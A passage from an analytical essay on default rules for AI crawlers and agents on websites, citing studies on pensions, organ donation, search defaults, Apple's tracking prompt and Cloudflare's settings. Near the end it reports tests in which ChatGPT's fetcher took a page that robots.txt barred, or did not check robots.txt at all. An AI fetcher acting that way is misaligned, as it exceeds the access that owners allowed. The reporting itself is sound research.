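That objection leads to the best reply to the sceptics, which is that most of their alternatives still need a default. If the law requires every agent to identify itself, someone still has to decide whether an agent that does so may enter the lamp shop, whose owner has never written anything about agents. Payment raises the same question, because the law must settle whether an owner who hasn't agreed to the price has sold anything. Liability for a stolen password doesn't depend on a default, but liability for entering without permission does, since a court has to know what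 the owner's silence meant. A legislature could avoid this by admitting or excluding all agents everywhere, but then owners would lose their choice.

A default also decides who has to act first. Before 2010, bank customers who didn't want overdraft coverage had to discover that they had it and ask their bank to remove it. After that, banks had to ask customers for permission. Willis accepts that a default companies oppose can still make people aware of an option, and that companies spend money on undoing it only when that is profitable. Willis also thinks that a website that has to ask for consent is conspicuously admitting that it tracks people, though Dutch users learned little from this because nearly every website asked.

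The overdraft rule also partly worked. At the large banks in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's study, 55% of the heaviest overdraft users hadn't signed up for overdraft coverage by the end of 2010, and under the old rule their banks could have enrolled them all automatically. Some would presumably have refused coverage anyway, and not every bank pushed hard, so the default doesn't account for all of that 55%. The rule looks like a modest success compared with having no rule, though it was a failure by the standard of automatic pension enrollment.

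Whether a company will try to undo a default depends on what each permission is worth to it and what asking costs. If a vendor earns $100 a year from each customer who connects an inbox, it can afford to ask many times. An AI developer won't ask for access to a page about lamps if the page is worth a cent to it and asking costs $2.

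## How strongly defaults hold in experiments and public policy

An AI developer won't ask a page's owner for permission when asking would cost more than the page is worth, so the default applies unless the owner changes it. How much the default matters then depends on how many owners keep it and whether keeping it changes what happens to their pages. Evidence on website defaults is still new, but researchers have studied defaults in pensions and organ donation for decades, and in search engines and phone apps more recently.

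### Two classic results

In a 2003 online experiment, 161 people imagined that they had just moved to a new US state and said whether they would be organ donors there. Some started as non-donors and could opt in, others started as donors and could opt out, and a third group had to choose. Changing the starting status took one click. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) recounts that 42% agreed to donate under the opt-in rule, 82% under the opt-out rule and 79% when they had to choose.

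Most people who had to answer wanted to donate, so the opt-in rule, not the opt-out rule, misrepresented their preferences. Suppose 40% of people keep the default and 79% of the rest choose to donate, as in the group that had to answer. Then 47% (0.6 × 79%) would be donors under the opt-in rule and 87% (47% + 40%) under the opt-out rule. These figures are fairly close to the real results for groups of about 50 people. In this simple model, the gap in donor rates between the two defaults equals the share of people who keep the default, whatever the others prefer.

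Official registers show a much wider gap. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a comparison of 11 European countries, also from 2003. About 98% of people counted as consenting to organ donation in the seven opt-out countries, and about 15% in the four opt-in countries. Changing the default could involve forms, phone calls and letters, which probably explains part of the difference. But when the Netherlands, then an opt-in country of 15.8 million people, sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, the share who consented did not change.

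The best-known pension study concerns a large US company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan in April 1998. Among those hired afterwards, 86% took part, compared with about half of those hired in the year before. This comparison understates the effect because the earlier group had about a year longer to join. After the same time in the job, only 37% of them had joined. Automatic enrollment also narrowed the differences between groups, raising participation from 22% to 81% among Black employees and from 43% to 88% among white employees.

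Most of the new participants also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had chosen, a combination that few other employees picked. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes a warning from the original study that keeping these defaults might leave total savings lower after a few years than under a plan that makes employees decide.

### The average effect, and why it varies so much

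In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out rules, covering 73,675 people. On average, the opt-in and opt-out groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). For yes-or-no choices, people were on average 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option when it was the default.

Defaults had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. The results varied widely, and about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Someone who sets a default therefore can't count on a shift of 27 points.

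Jachimowicz and colleagues compared studies of defaults to test three reasons people keep them: they take the default as advice (endorsement), avoid the effort of leaving it (ease) or dislike losing what they have (endowment). Two trained raters scored how strongly each study's design would trigger each reason. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored higher on endorsement or endowment. Ease made no detectable difference, but few studies varied it much. Governments and companies do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

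Cloudflare's default settings could easily work through endorsement, since a small shop may assume that its network provider knows best. The rule that a missing robots.txt file means open access can't work through endorsement on an owner who has never heard of the file. That owner keeps the default out of ignorance, an effect most experiments can't measure because their participants at least see the question. The average effect in experiments therefore probably understates how strongly the default holds for such owners.

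Defaults may have less effect on owners who think hard about the choice. White and colleagues ran four experiments in which people decided whether to give money to a charity or service organization. In the first, participants could donate a 10-cent bonus, and those who decided quickly followed the default most. In later experiments, the researchers limited the time people had to decide, in some cases to two seconds. Defaults mattered much more when people had little time, and made little or no difference when they had longer.

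White and colleagues also sorted ten earlier articles by how long the decision probably took. All three articles about quick decisions, such as taxi tips, found a default effect. Of the seven about slower decisions, five found no effect or a reverse effect. In one of those five, 52% of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when vaccination was the default, and 75% did when it wasn't. The pension study is an exception, since employees had months to decide and mostly kept the default anyway. More time probably weakens a default only if people use that time to think about the choice.

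### Enrolled, but not much better off

Pensions also provide the best evidence on whether a default that holds achieves anything. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 workers hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. The average gain across all nine firms was also 0.6%, whereas extrapolating from each worker's first year, as early studies did, would have suggested 2.6%.

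One reason is that many workers who had to opt in later caught up by enrolling or by raising their contributions on their own. Many also left their jobs before they were entitled to keep all of the employer's matching contributions. Workers who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. Workers were also much less likely to stay with automatic increases than with automatic enrollment. In 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third.

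Nine firms are a small sample, and Choi and colleagues report a higher rate in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, where about 63% accepted the first increase. But even when they assumed this rate, their estimated gain was far below the early estimates.

Website owners who start out refusing AI training can allow it later, but a late refusal doesn't undo training that has already happened. An open default for AI training may therefore have a larger lasting effect than the pension evidence suggests.

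### More consent, but few extra donors

Opt-out rules for organ donation are meant to increase transplants. A comparison of European countries from 1991 to 2001 estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in rules, after adjusting for wealth, religion and hospitals. Such comparisons can miss other differences between countries. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), treated the default as one factor among many and recommended that governments invest in the services that obtain and transplant organs.

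Dallacker and colleagues tracked organ donation in five places (Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales) before and after each switched to an opt-out rule. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year over the whole period, with no detectable additional increase from the switch.

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept an opt-in rule. Relative to the estimated numbers without the switch, deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, which could be due to chance. Living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%.

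In surveys and experiments, the same researchers found that people under an opt-out rule were more likely to think there were already enough organs, and so were less willing to donate while alive. This explanation is plausible, but the estimated 29% fall is uncertain. The statistical range runs from almost no fall to one nearly twice as large, and three of the six countries switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals.

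The rise in recorded consent had so little effect partly because donation also depends on other people. In many opt-out systems, doctors still ask the family, and relatives who doubt that the dead person ever made a choice can refuse. A hospital also needs staff and equipment to use a donated organ.

A website's refusal similarly works only if the crawler's operator obeys it. Suppose 10% of sites have refusals written by their owners, and a new closed default adds refusals to another 50%. Operators obey 70% of the refusals that owners wrote but only 40% of those that a provider set, because they doubt that these reflect what the owner wants. The share of sites that are effectively closed then rises from 7% to 27% (7% + 0.4 × 50%), an increase of 20 points, although recorded refusals rise by 50. A default that a network provider enforces by blocking requests depends much less on the operator's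 cooperation.

### The dispute over publication bias

Striking results are easier to publish than dull ones, so the average effect in published studies can be too high. This publication bias has caused a long argument about nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave the options and their prices much the same. Defaults, reminders and simpler letters are all nudges.

A 2022 review combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average nudging effect of d = 0.43. Two other teams reanalyzed the data that year with methods meant to account for unpublished results, and found averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

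Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a reanalysis from September 2026, disputes that conclusion. It notes that 91% of the published results are positive. The two corrections assume that true effects are spread evenly on both sides of their average, so they attribute the shortage of negative results to researchers not publishing them. But the same data would appear if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked very well, and hardly any backfired, so the data can't show which explanation is right. Under the two corrected models, the nudges that work in the intended direction still have average effects of 0.44 and 0.26.

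That last point proves less than it may seem to, because an average of only positive effects has to be positive. The argument about variation is stronger, because a very effective default and a useless leaflet may have a modest average effect that describes neither of them.

DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the results of every trial by two large US nudge teams, published or not. In the 126 trials that met their criteria, covering 23 million people, nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points, and publication bias could account for the whole gap. However, DellaVigna and Linos excluded the one trial that changed a default. They say that defaults tend to have larger effects, citing the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

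The dispute has since spread to climate policy. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 144 estimates of attempts to change people's habits without paying them in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, which first circulated in 2025. After correction, they found a 98% probability that the average effect was zero. For the 11 estimates of nudges, however, the effect shrank from 0.35 to 0.17, and the evidence slightly favored a real effect. The overall result was also inconclusive under a narrower set of corrections.

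Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their studies of defaults for publication bias. They found that, if anything, large effects were missing, and correcting for this raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. But they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much, so the 27-point figure is somewhat suspect. The broader finding that defaults can change what many people do is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on an average of small studies. The jump from 37% to 86% came from a whole company's records, and publication bias can't explain a change of that size.

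### A randomized test with search engines

During the US government's case against Microsoft in the 1990s, its lawyers compared internet providers that did and didn't make Internet Explorer the default browser. According to Network Law Review's *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, the browser's share rose from 20% to 90% at providers that made it the default and from 20% to 30% at those that didn't. The providers weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

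Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, did randomize. They recruited 2,354 US desktop users, almost all of whom mainly used Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension. Google users received one of several offers:

| Offer to Google users | Share who switched to Bing | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A free choice of default, with help in setting it | 1.2% | |
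| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then a free choice | 58% | 33% of those who switched chose to keep Bing |
| $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then no further instructions | 81% | Bing's share among those who switched was 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months |

The third row shows that many people keep a default they didn't want, so defaults can matter even though people with a free choice kept what they had (first row). In the exit survey, 38% of those still using Bing said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or felt too lazy. Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching takes negligible effort, but that about a third of users persistently pay no attention to the setting.

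In their simulations, a choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay with Bing. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

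The participants were better educated and richer than most Americans, and the study left out phones. Three of the researchers had worked for Microsoft's research division, another had consulted for Google, and Microsoft supplied data. But the experiment recorded what people actually did over two months, which few studies of defaults do.

The results imply that asking website owners to choose mostly records what they already believe. An owner who has only heard bad things about AI agents will probably refuse them, just as Google users who had never tried Bing refused Bing. Letting owners try allowing access before they choose would work for a shopping agent, which they can turn away next month, but not for training, because any training done during the trial can't be undone.

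### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021, Apple changed the default for tracking on iPhones. Until then, an app could track a user across other companies' apps unless the user had turned this off in the phone's settings. Since then, each app has had to ask first, and an app that doesn't ask has no permission to track.

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, analyzed billions of ad views in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of Apple ad traffic that apps could track fell from 73% to 18% after Apple switched tracking from opt-out to opt-in. Ads shown to trackable users sold for 51% more, so app publishers lost about 21% of their ad revenue from Apple users. Koschella runs an advertising technology company, which has an interest in showing that the change was expensive.

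Apple's default held much better than the overdraft rule that banks undid, although app makers, like the banks, were motivated to oppose it and dealt directly with the people choosing. Apple wrote most of the question, doesn't let an app ask again after a refusal, and withholds the phone's advertising identifier from any app without permission. Enforcement had gaps, though, and Kraft and colleagues mention earlier research showing that many apps could still collect other details about a device and use them to recognize it.

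Industry estimates of how many people agree to tracking range from 4% to 50%. Soon after the change, one analytics firm found that 4% of US users were opting in, according to IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT*. Advanced Television's *Data* (2025) reported 50% from another firm, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *Adjust Report* gave 38% worldwide for the first quarter of 2026. The firms probably count different things. Children can't agree, some adults block all such requests, and some apps never ask. If 80% of traffic came from adults who allow requests, apps asked 60% of them, and 38% of those said yes, apps could track 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.38, or about 18%, of the total. One firm could then report 38%, counting only people who were asked, while another reported 18%, counting everyone.

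The wording of the question also matters. For its own personalized ads, Apple uses a different wording from the one it requires of other companies, stressing the benefits and leaving out the word "tracking". Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain one of the two versions at random. With the wording required of other companies, 13% said they would agree, compared with 25% for Apple's own. The required wording also made people more likely to think, wrongly, that the app would learn their location. These were survey answers, and two of the researchers work for Meta, which depends on such advertising. Still, the difference suggests that asking a question isn't necessarily more neutral than setting a default.

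The effects on businesses varied among those studied. PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads* describes a four-year study in which hardly any apps began charging because of the change, although developers altered what data they collected. The University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025) reports that online retailers lost revenue, especially small and medium-sized ones, which had relied on the data to find customers.

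### From individuals to website owners

Nearly all this evidence concerns individuals deciding for themselves, while many website owners are firms. Large publishers already know what they want from crawlers, so White and colleagues' results suggest that the default will barely affect their decisions. The owner of a lamp shop with two employees, however, may give the crawler setting less thought than a phone user gives to an app's request. In a medium-sized firm, it may be no one's job to choose the setting. The marketing department may want visitors while the lawyers worry about copyright, and the person with the password may have no authority to decide.

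Experiments on business decisions offer only limited evidence of how strongly defaults hold. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), laboratory participants set prices in a market. Those who were nudged to avoid price wars or given a ready-made pricing algorithm charged more than those who received neither. Preset options apparently influence people acting as sellers too, but the effect may differ in companies, where lawyers and managers can review such choices.

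Owners may also start leaving such settings to AI agents. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested how agents respond to several kinds of nudge, including a default, in a game where a player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can pay to see more of their contents. The agents were hypersensitive to the nudges. If agents that manage websites behave the same way, owners who delegate the decision could end up with the default more often than owners who make it themselves.

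Letting AI agents make purchases is also a smaller step for a shop than allowing AI training. The owner can see the orders, notice a problem and change the setting. Training gives the owner no such feedback, so I expect shops to change a training default less often than a purchasing default, whether the defaults allow or block access.

### What would settle the question

A company that hosts small websites could run the most useful experiment. It would randomly assign new customers an open default, a closed default or a required choice, and a year later record each site's setting and whether the owner knew about it. With about 1,100 sites in each group, the company could reliably tell a refusal rate of 20% from one of 25%. It should also compare the sites' visits and sales, and log which crawlers and agents fetched pages, since refusals they ignored would otherwise count as successes.

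The host could then pay a random sample of owners to learn what each kind of access involves and choose again. Their choices would show which default comes closest to what informed owners want. The prompted group in the 2003 experiment served the same purpose for organ donation, although its members had only a few lines to read.

Even a good experiment of this kind would miss how AI companies respond when a default changes everywhere. They can ignore a few thousand closed sites, but if half the web closed, they might start paying for access, use copies of pages hosted elsewhere, or disregard refusals they had previously obeyed. To study those responses, researchers would have to compare whole countries or large network providers before and after a switch, as Güntürkün and colleagues did with countries and organ donation. Very few governments or providers can change the default for that many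 sites, so there would be only a handful of cases to compare.

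## What website owners did when AI crawler defaults changed

Cloudflare is one of the few companies that can change a default for a large number of websites. Since 2024 it has repeatedly changed, or promised to change, what happens to AI crawlers when a site's owner does nothing. It didn't assign customers to different defaults at random, and most of the figures are its own. It also benefits financially when more sites refuse crawlers, because it sells protection against bots and runs a scheme for AI companies to pay publishers. But most other surveys cover only popular sites, so Cloudflare's figures are probably the best evidence about small ones.

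### From a button to a question

In July 2024 Cloudflare gave every customer, including those on its free plan, a button that blocked AI scrapers. Scrapers were still allowed by default, so owners had to click the button to block them. Fortune (2024) described the tool as blunt, partly because owners couldn't block one crawler and allow another. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, conceded that people "didn't know whether to push the button or not".

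Cloudflare (2025) reported that by July 2025 more than a million customers had used its one-click option to block AI crawlers, opting out of a default that let the crawlers in. It is hard to say what share of website owners this was, because one customer may have a single hobby site while another, such as a web design agency, manages hundreds of sites.

The blocking seems to have had some effect. GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, reached 35% of the sites behind Cloudflare in mid-2024 and 29% a year later, even though it was sending far more requests by then. Cloudflare links the drop to customers blocking the crawler.

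After Cloudflare's July 2025 announcement, new customers were asked to choose whether to allow AI crawlers, although Columbia Journalism Review reported the change as a switch to a closed default. The choice wasn't neutral, because Cloudflare encouraged every new site to turn on a managed robots.txt, a file that Cloudflare writes and updates. Cloudflare uses the file to ask training crawlers to stay away, but doesn't restrict search engines with it.

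Twelve weeks later, Cloudflare (2025) counted more than 3.8 million domains using the managed file. The button had taken a year to reach a million customers, though domains and customers aren't strictly comparable. Still, asking people during site setup probably reaches many who would never have opened the security settings.

### The plan that would have blocked Googlebot

In July 2026 Cloudflare gave owners separate controls for Search, Agent and Training traffic, and announced defaults for some existing domains as well as new ones. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*, Cloudflare said in its press release that free customers who hadn't changed their settings by 15 September would also start blocking training crawlers and agents on pages with ads. That would have been an unusually large test of blocking by default, on people who had shown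 no interest in the setting.

Mixed-use crawlers, which collect pages for AI training and other purposes, caused the trouble. They made up over 36% of crawler activity in June 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Googlebot is the most important of them. Owners can admit it but refuse AI training by disallowing "Google-Extended" in robots.txt, which tells Google how it may use the pages Googlebot fetches. A network block acts earlier, when Googlebot requests a page, and the request is the same whatever Google plans to do with the copy. Cloudflare therefore has to either admit Googlebot or block it entirely.

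Cloudflare's earlier blocks on AI training had exempted mixed-use crawlers. The July plan would have ended that exemption, so a site that blocked training could have lost its place in Google's results.

The plan would also have changed what the old "Block AI bots" button did for customers who had already switched it on. Someone who clicked it in 2024 to keep their writing out of chatbots would have started blocking Google in 2026, unless they noticed Cloudflare's warnings and opted out.

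In *Google's AI advantage*, a Cloudflare post from early 2026, Palmieri and Hufnagel found that almost no website disallowed Googlebot completely. Among customers using Cloudflare's crawler-blocking tool, nearly seven times as many sites blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. Palmieri and Hufnagel were arguing that Britain's competition regulator should make Google split its crawler. But their figures are also a good argument against the July plan, which would have given owners who expressed no preference a refusal that almost no owner chooses.

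Cloudflare began to retreat in August. Lee's *Say it once* offered operators of mixed-use crawlers a way to keep their access to sites that refuse training. They would have to respect a "no training" preference in robots.txt, let sites opt out of AI summaries, report which pages they had made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training didn't hurt a site's search results.

The September controls put this into practice with a new "Disallow AI Training" setting, which Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes alongside the other three:

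| Owner's setting for Training | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, including for search |

Cloudflare now labels the three mixed-use crawlers "Accountable", though the label seems to be based partly on their operators' promises. In August, PPC Land noted that no major operator offered page-by-page reports on training, and Microsoft doesn't expect to read the new robots.txt rule until early 2027. Even then, Cloudflare lets these crawlers fetch the page, so a website owner's refusal depends on the crawler's operator honoring it.

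### Who starts with which default

The August announcement also changed the default settings for new customers. While adding a site, they can tick a statement that they earn money from pages with ads on that site. Cloudflare then sets Training to Disallow for those who tick it and adds no blocks for those who don't. This default covers only training, so it is unclear whether the July plan to block agents on pages with ads took effect, or whether Cloudflare changed the settings of free customers who had done nothing.

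An owner who ticks that statement is describing their income, and Cloudflare infers from it whether they want to allow AI training. This is reasonable for a recipe blog, which loses money when a chatbot supplies the recipe. It works less well for the photographer who took the lamp seller's pictures. Her portfolio probably has no ads, so it allows training by default, although she may object more strongly than the blogger.

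For new customers, Cloudflare also turns on Bot Preference Sync, which writes an owner's settings into robots.txt so that the file matches the blocks. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that three settings can't express a policy for each crawler. For example, a newspaper that has licensed its archive to one AI company wants to admit that company's crawler and refuse the others. Lee answers that such customers can turn the sync off and write their own file, which is easy enough for a newspaper with a web team.

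Cloudflare has since added separate settings for the leading personal agents, according to its *Changelog*, so a shop can now admit one company's assistant and refuse another's. But each new option gives owners another decision to make, and those who find this tiresome will presumably leave more settings unchanged.

Cloudflare serves crawlers a different text for free customers who have no robots.txt file and haven't asked it to manage one. The text defines search, AI input and AI training but includes no preference about any of them, according to Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* documentation. Crawlers may therefore still fetch everything.

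When Cloudflare writes a refusal, it adds that the restriction is an express reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive. A developer could argue that an owner who only ticked a statement about advertising hasn't expressly reserved any rights. The Hamburg judgments don't settle this, because the picture agency in that case had objected in its own terms.

### How much of the 17% is choice?

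By late September 2026, 17% of sites on Cloudflare were blocking AI training and under 1% were blocking search, according to Rijo. Some of the 17% had turned the block on themselves, and others had chosen it when asked at signup. A few had probably been given it after saying they carried ads, but this group must have been small because Cloudflare had been asking about ads for only a few weeks.

A closed default covering all customers with ads would probably have pushed the share of sites blocking training on at least some pages well above 17%. If 30% of the other sites show ads and nine in ten of their owners keep the default, the share would rise to about 39% (17% + 83% × 30% × 90%). A jump of that size in next year's figures would show that the default was working, but not that the extra owners wanted to block training.

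So most of the 17% probably did something, even if they only accepted a recommended option. It is unclear how many would have refused without the recommendation, since small owners may have taken it as expert advice.

The other 83% are harder to interpret because some owners have never opened the settings, while others may allow crawling on purpose. Lee suggests that an online shop may want AI companies to crawl and train on everything, so that its products come up when someone asks a chatbot for "the best sofa for a small apartment".

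At least 17 times as many sites refuse training as refuse search, which suggests that many owners distinguish between the two. Owners control both on the same screen, so inertia should keep both at "Allow" to about the same extent. But Cloudflare's managed file also allows search and refuses training, so the gap partly reflects Cloudflare's view of what owners want.

### Owners left to act alone

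Robots.txt files once showed what owners did without a provider's help. In June 2025 Cloudflare examined the 10,000 most popular domains and found that about 37% had such a file. Of those files, 7.8% disallowed GPTBot, so about 3% of all the domains did. Only 5.6% of the files disallowed Google-Extended, and fewer than 5% disallowed ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. Cloudflare thinks owners wanted to refuse training in general but missed some of the names they needed to list. That is plausible, though some may also have worried that disallowing Google-Extended would hurt them in Google's search results.

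Fewer than 100 of the domains had gained a robots.txt file since January. Most of the change came from owners who already had one and replaced partial restrictions with complete ones.

Thunderbit, which sells web-scraping software, found much higher rates in 2026. Of 7,248 popular sites whose files it could read, 20.3% refused at least one AI crawler, and 17.0% had a rule written specifically for AI. The other 3.3% presumably refuse bots in general. The rise since 2025 is probably smaller than it looks, because Thunderbit left out sites without a readable file, while Cloudflare's list may include domains that have no ordinary web pages.

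In those files, Common Crawl's crawler was refused most often, at 16.3%, followed by GPTBot at 15.8% and Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, at 14.9%. Thunderbit concludes that publishers are targeting the training data rather than particular AI brands. But GPTBot had a clear lead in Cloudflare's 2025 survey, and the rates would also be nearly equal if many owners had pasted in the same list or let a provider write it. Cloudflare's managed file names all three crawlers.

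A researcher who counts refusals in robots.txt files can therefore no longer assume that website owners wrote them. Cloudflare marks the beginning and end of its own lines with comments, so the researcher could count them separately. Otherwise, a change to one company's sign-up screen could look as if owners across the web had changed their minds.

### People who would refuse if they knew how

Many owners who object to crawlers never edit their robots.txt file. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) reports a survey of about 200 professional artists. Nearly all wanted a tool to deter AI crawlers, but most had never heard of robots.txt.

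Many artists couldn't have edited robots.txt even if they had known about it, because more than three-quarters of the artists' websites that Liu and colleagues examined were on hosting platforms that didn't let customers change the file. Squarespace, a website builder, did offer a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists using Squarespace had turned the switch on.

The artists in the survey weren't necessarily the ones with Squarespace sites, and people who answer a survey about AI crawlers may dislike them more than most. Even so, it is hard to believe that the other 83% were all content to let AI companies use their work. Artists know what they have to lose and have discussed it widely since image generators appeared. If only one in six of them finds a switch, a crawler's operator can infer almost nothing from a shop owner not opting out, since the shop owner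 has less reason to look for one.

Artists are also the group that Cloudflare's current default serves worst. They tend to earn money from commissions and prints, so they would truthfully leave the statement about ads unticked, and their sites would start out open to AI training. A second question, such as whether the site shows the owner's own creative work, would identify many of them. Asking directly about training would be simpler, but owners would need some idea of what training means.

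### Newspapers refuse and misinformation sites don't

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of misinformation sites. Among the reputable sites, 60.0% disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites disallowed an average of 15.5 crawlers each, while the misinformation sites disallowed fewer than one.

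In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites had refused an AI crawler. The share rose to almost 60% by May 2025, before Cloudflare began asking new customers about crawlers. Evidently, a default that allows crawlers doesn't stop owners from refusing them if they know what they want and employ people to act on it.

News publishers that blocked AI crawlers may have lost readers as a result. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and the Wharton School in which these publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Publishers that block crawlers may differ from others in ways that also affect traffic, so the figure calls for some caution, but it does not suggest that newspapers block crawlers because doing so has no downside.

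Thunderbit found that news organizations refuse AI crawlers more than any other sector, at 47%. The rate was 88% for German news sites, 80% for French ones and zero for Russian ones, and Thunderbit thinks law is the main reason. EU law gives a refusal legal force, which makes writing one more worthwhile, but it also covers German shops and hobby sites, so it can't explain why news stands out. News publishers also have trade associations to advise them, articles that chatbots can replace, and licenses they hope to sell.

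Owners of sites that spread false claims have the opposite incentive. They usually want as many readers as possible and may be glad if a chatbot repeats their claims. Some may know as little about robots.txt as the lamp seller does, but many would have chosen the open default anyway.

Suppose an AI system could read 1,000 news pages, 900 reputable and 100 containing misinformation. If no site owners refuse access, 10% of the pages it can read contain misinformation. If owners refuse at the rates that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured, and the system complies, it can read 360 reputable pages and 91 misinformation pages, so the share doubles to about 20%.

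A closed default wouldn't necessarily improve the mix, because it would depend on who bothers to grant permission:

| Rule, and who acts on it | Reputable pages left | Misinformation pages left | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody refuses | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Open default, with refusals at the measured rates | 360 | 91 | 20% |
| Closed default: 10% of reputable and 50% of misinformation pages permit access | 90 | 50 | 36% |
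| Closed default: 30% of reputable pages are licensed, 50% of misinformation pages permit access | 270 | 50 | 16% |

The permission rates in the last two rows are guesses, but people with something to promote will readily fill in a form to give permission, while a newspaper may wait for payment. Under a closed default, the quality of what AI systems read would depend heavily on whether their developers bought licenses.

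The 20% figure is probably too high for any one system. A site that blocks one crawler may allow another, developers filter out poor sources, and some developers have paid news publishers for access. Older copies of many articles also remain in public datasets. But publishers tend to block crawlers from their newest work, so a system that relies on old copies will know less about recent events.

Careful owners outside the news industry also refuse first. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) studied C4, a large public collection of web text for training language models. It found that robots.txt rules fully restricted about 5% of C4's text, but 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Under an open default, crawlers keep access to the abandoned forums described in earlier sections and gradually lose access to maintained sites.

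These refusals mostly concern training, and a user-directed agent can often still open a newspaper article whose publisher has refused GPTBot. Cloudflare's July plan would have extended refusals to agents on pages with ads. Many reputable news sites depend on advertising, so a new local newspaper joining Cloudflare would have blocked its readers' agents from the start. A propaganda site funded by a government or a wealthy backer doesn't need ads, so it would have stayed open to agents.

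## Whether AI companies obey a website's refusal

A refusal in robots.txt works only if the visiting program's operator reads the file and obeys it. Researchers have tested compliance by looking for barred text in trained AI models and by setting up their own websites to see which programs visit.

### What researchers saw

For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues took 1,796 sentences, published before May 2023, from sites whose robots.txt files refuse the main AI developers' crawlers. They gave three AI models one sentence at a time from an article and asked for the next. The response closely matched the original in 112 cases (6%) for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, 95 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and 65 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

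This is weaker evidence of disobedience than it looks. OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, only in August 2023, so no owner could have refused it by name when those articles appeared. The developers may have collected the text before the refusals existed. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that developers could have licensed the text or got it from a reseller. The prompt for these models also listed words from the missing sentence, which makes a close match easier.

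The website test is stronger evidence. In March 2025 Cui and colleagues used robots.txt to bar ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks about them, from one folder of a site they ran. They then asked ChatGPT to summarize a page in that folder. ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and, within the same second, fetched the barred page. At the time, OpenAI's documentation told site owners that they could use robots.txt to keep this program out. The test covered only one page on one site, but the server's log leaves little doubt about what happened.

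In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test between September and November 2026. They published pages containing unguessable codes and asked AI services questions that only someone who had read the page could answer. They tagged each page's address so they could match every visit to the service that sent it.

| Service | Name its fetcher gave | Did it request robots.txt? | Typical requests per question |
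|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | No | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | 1 |
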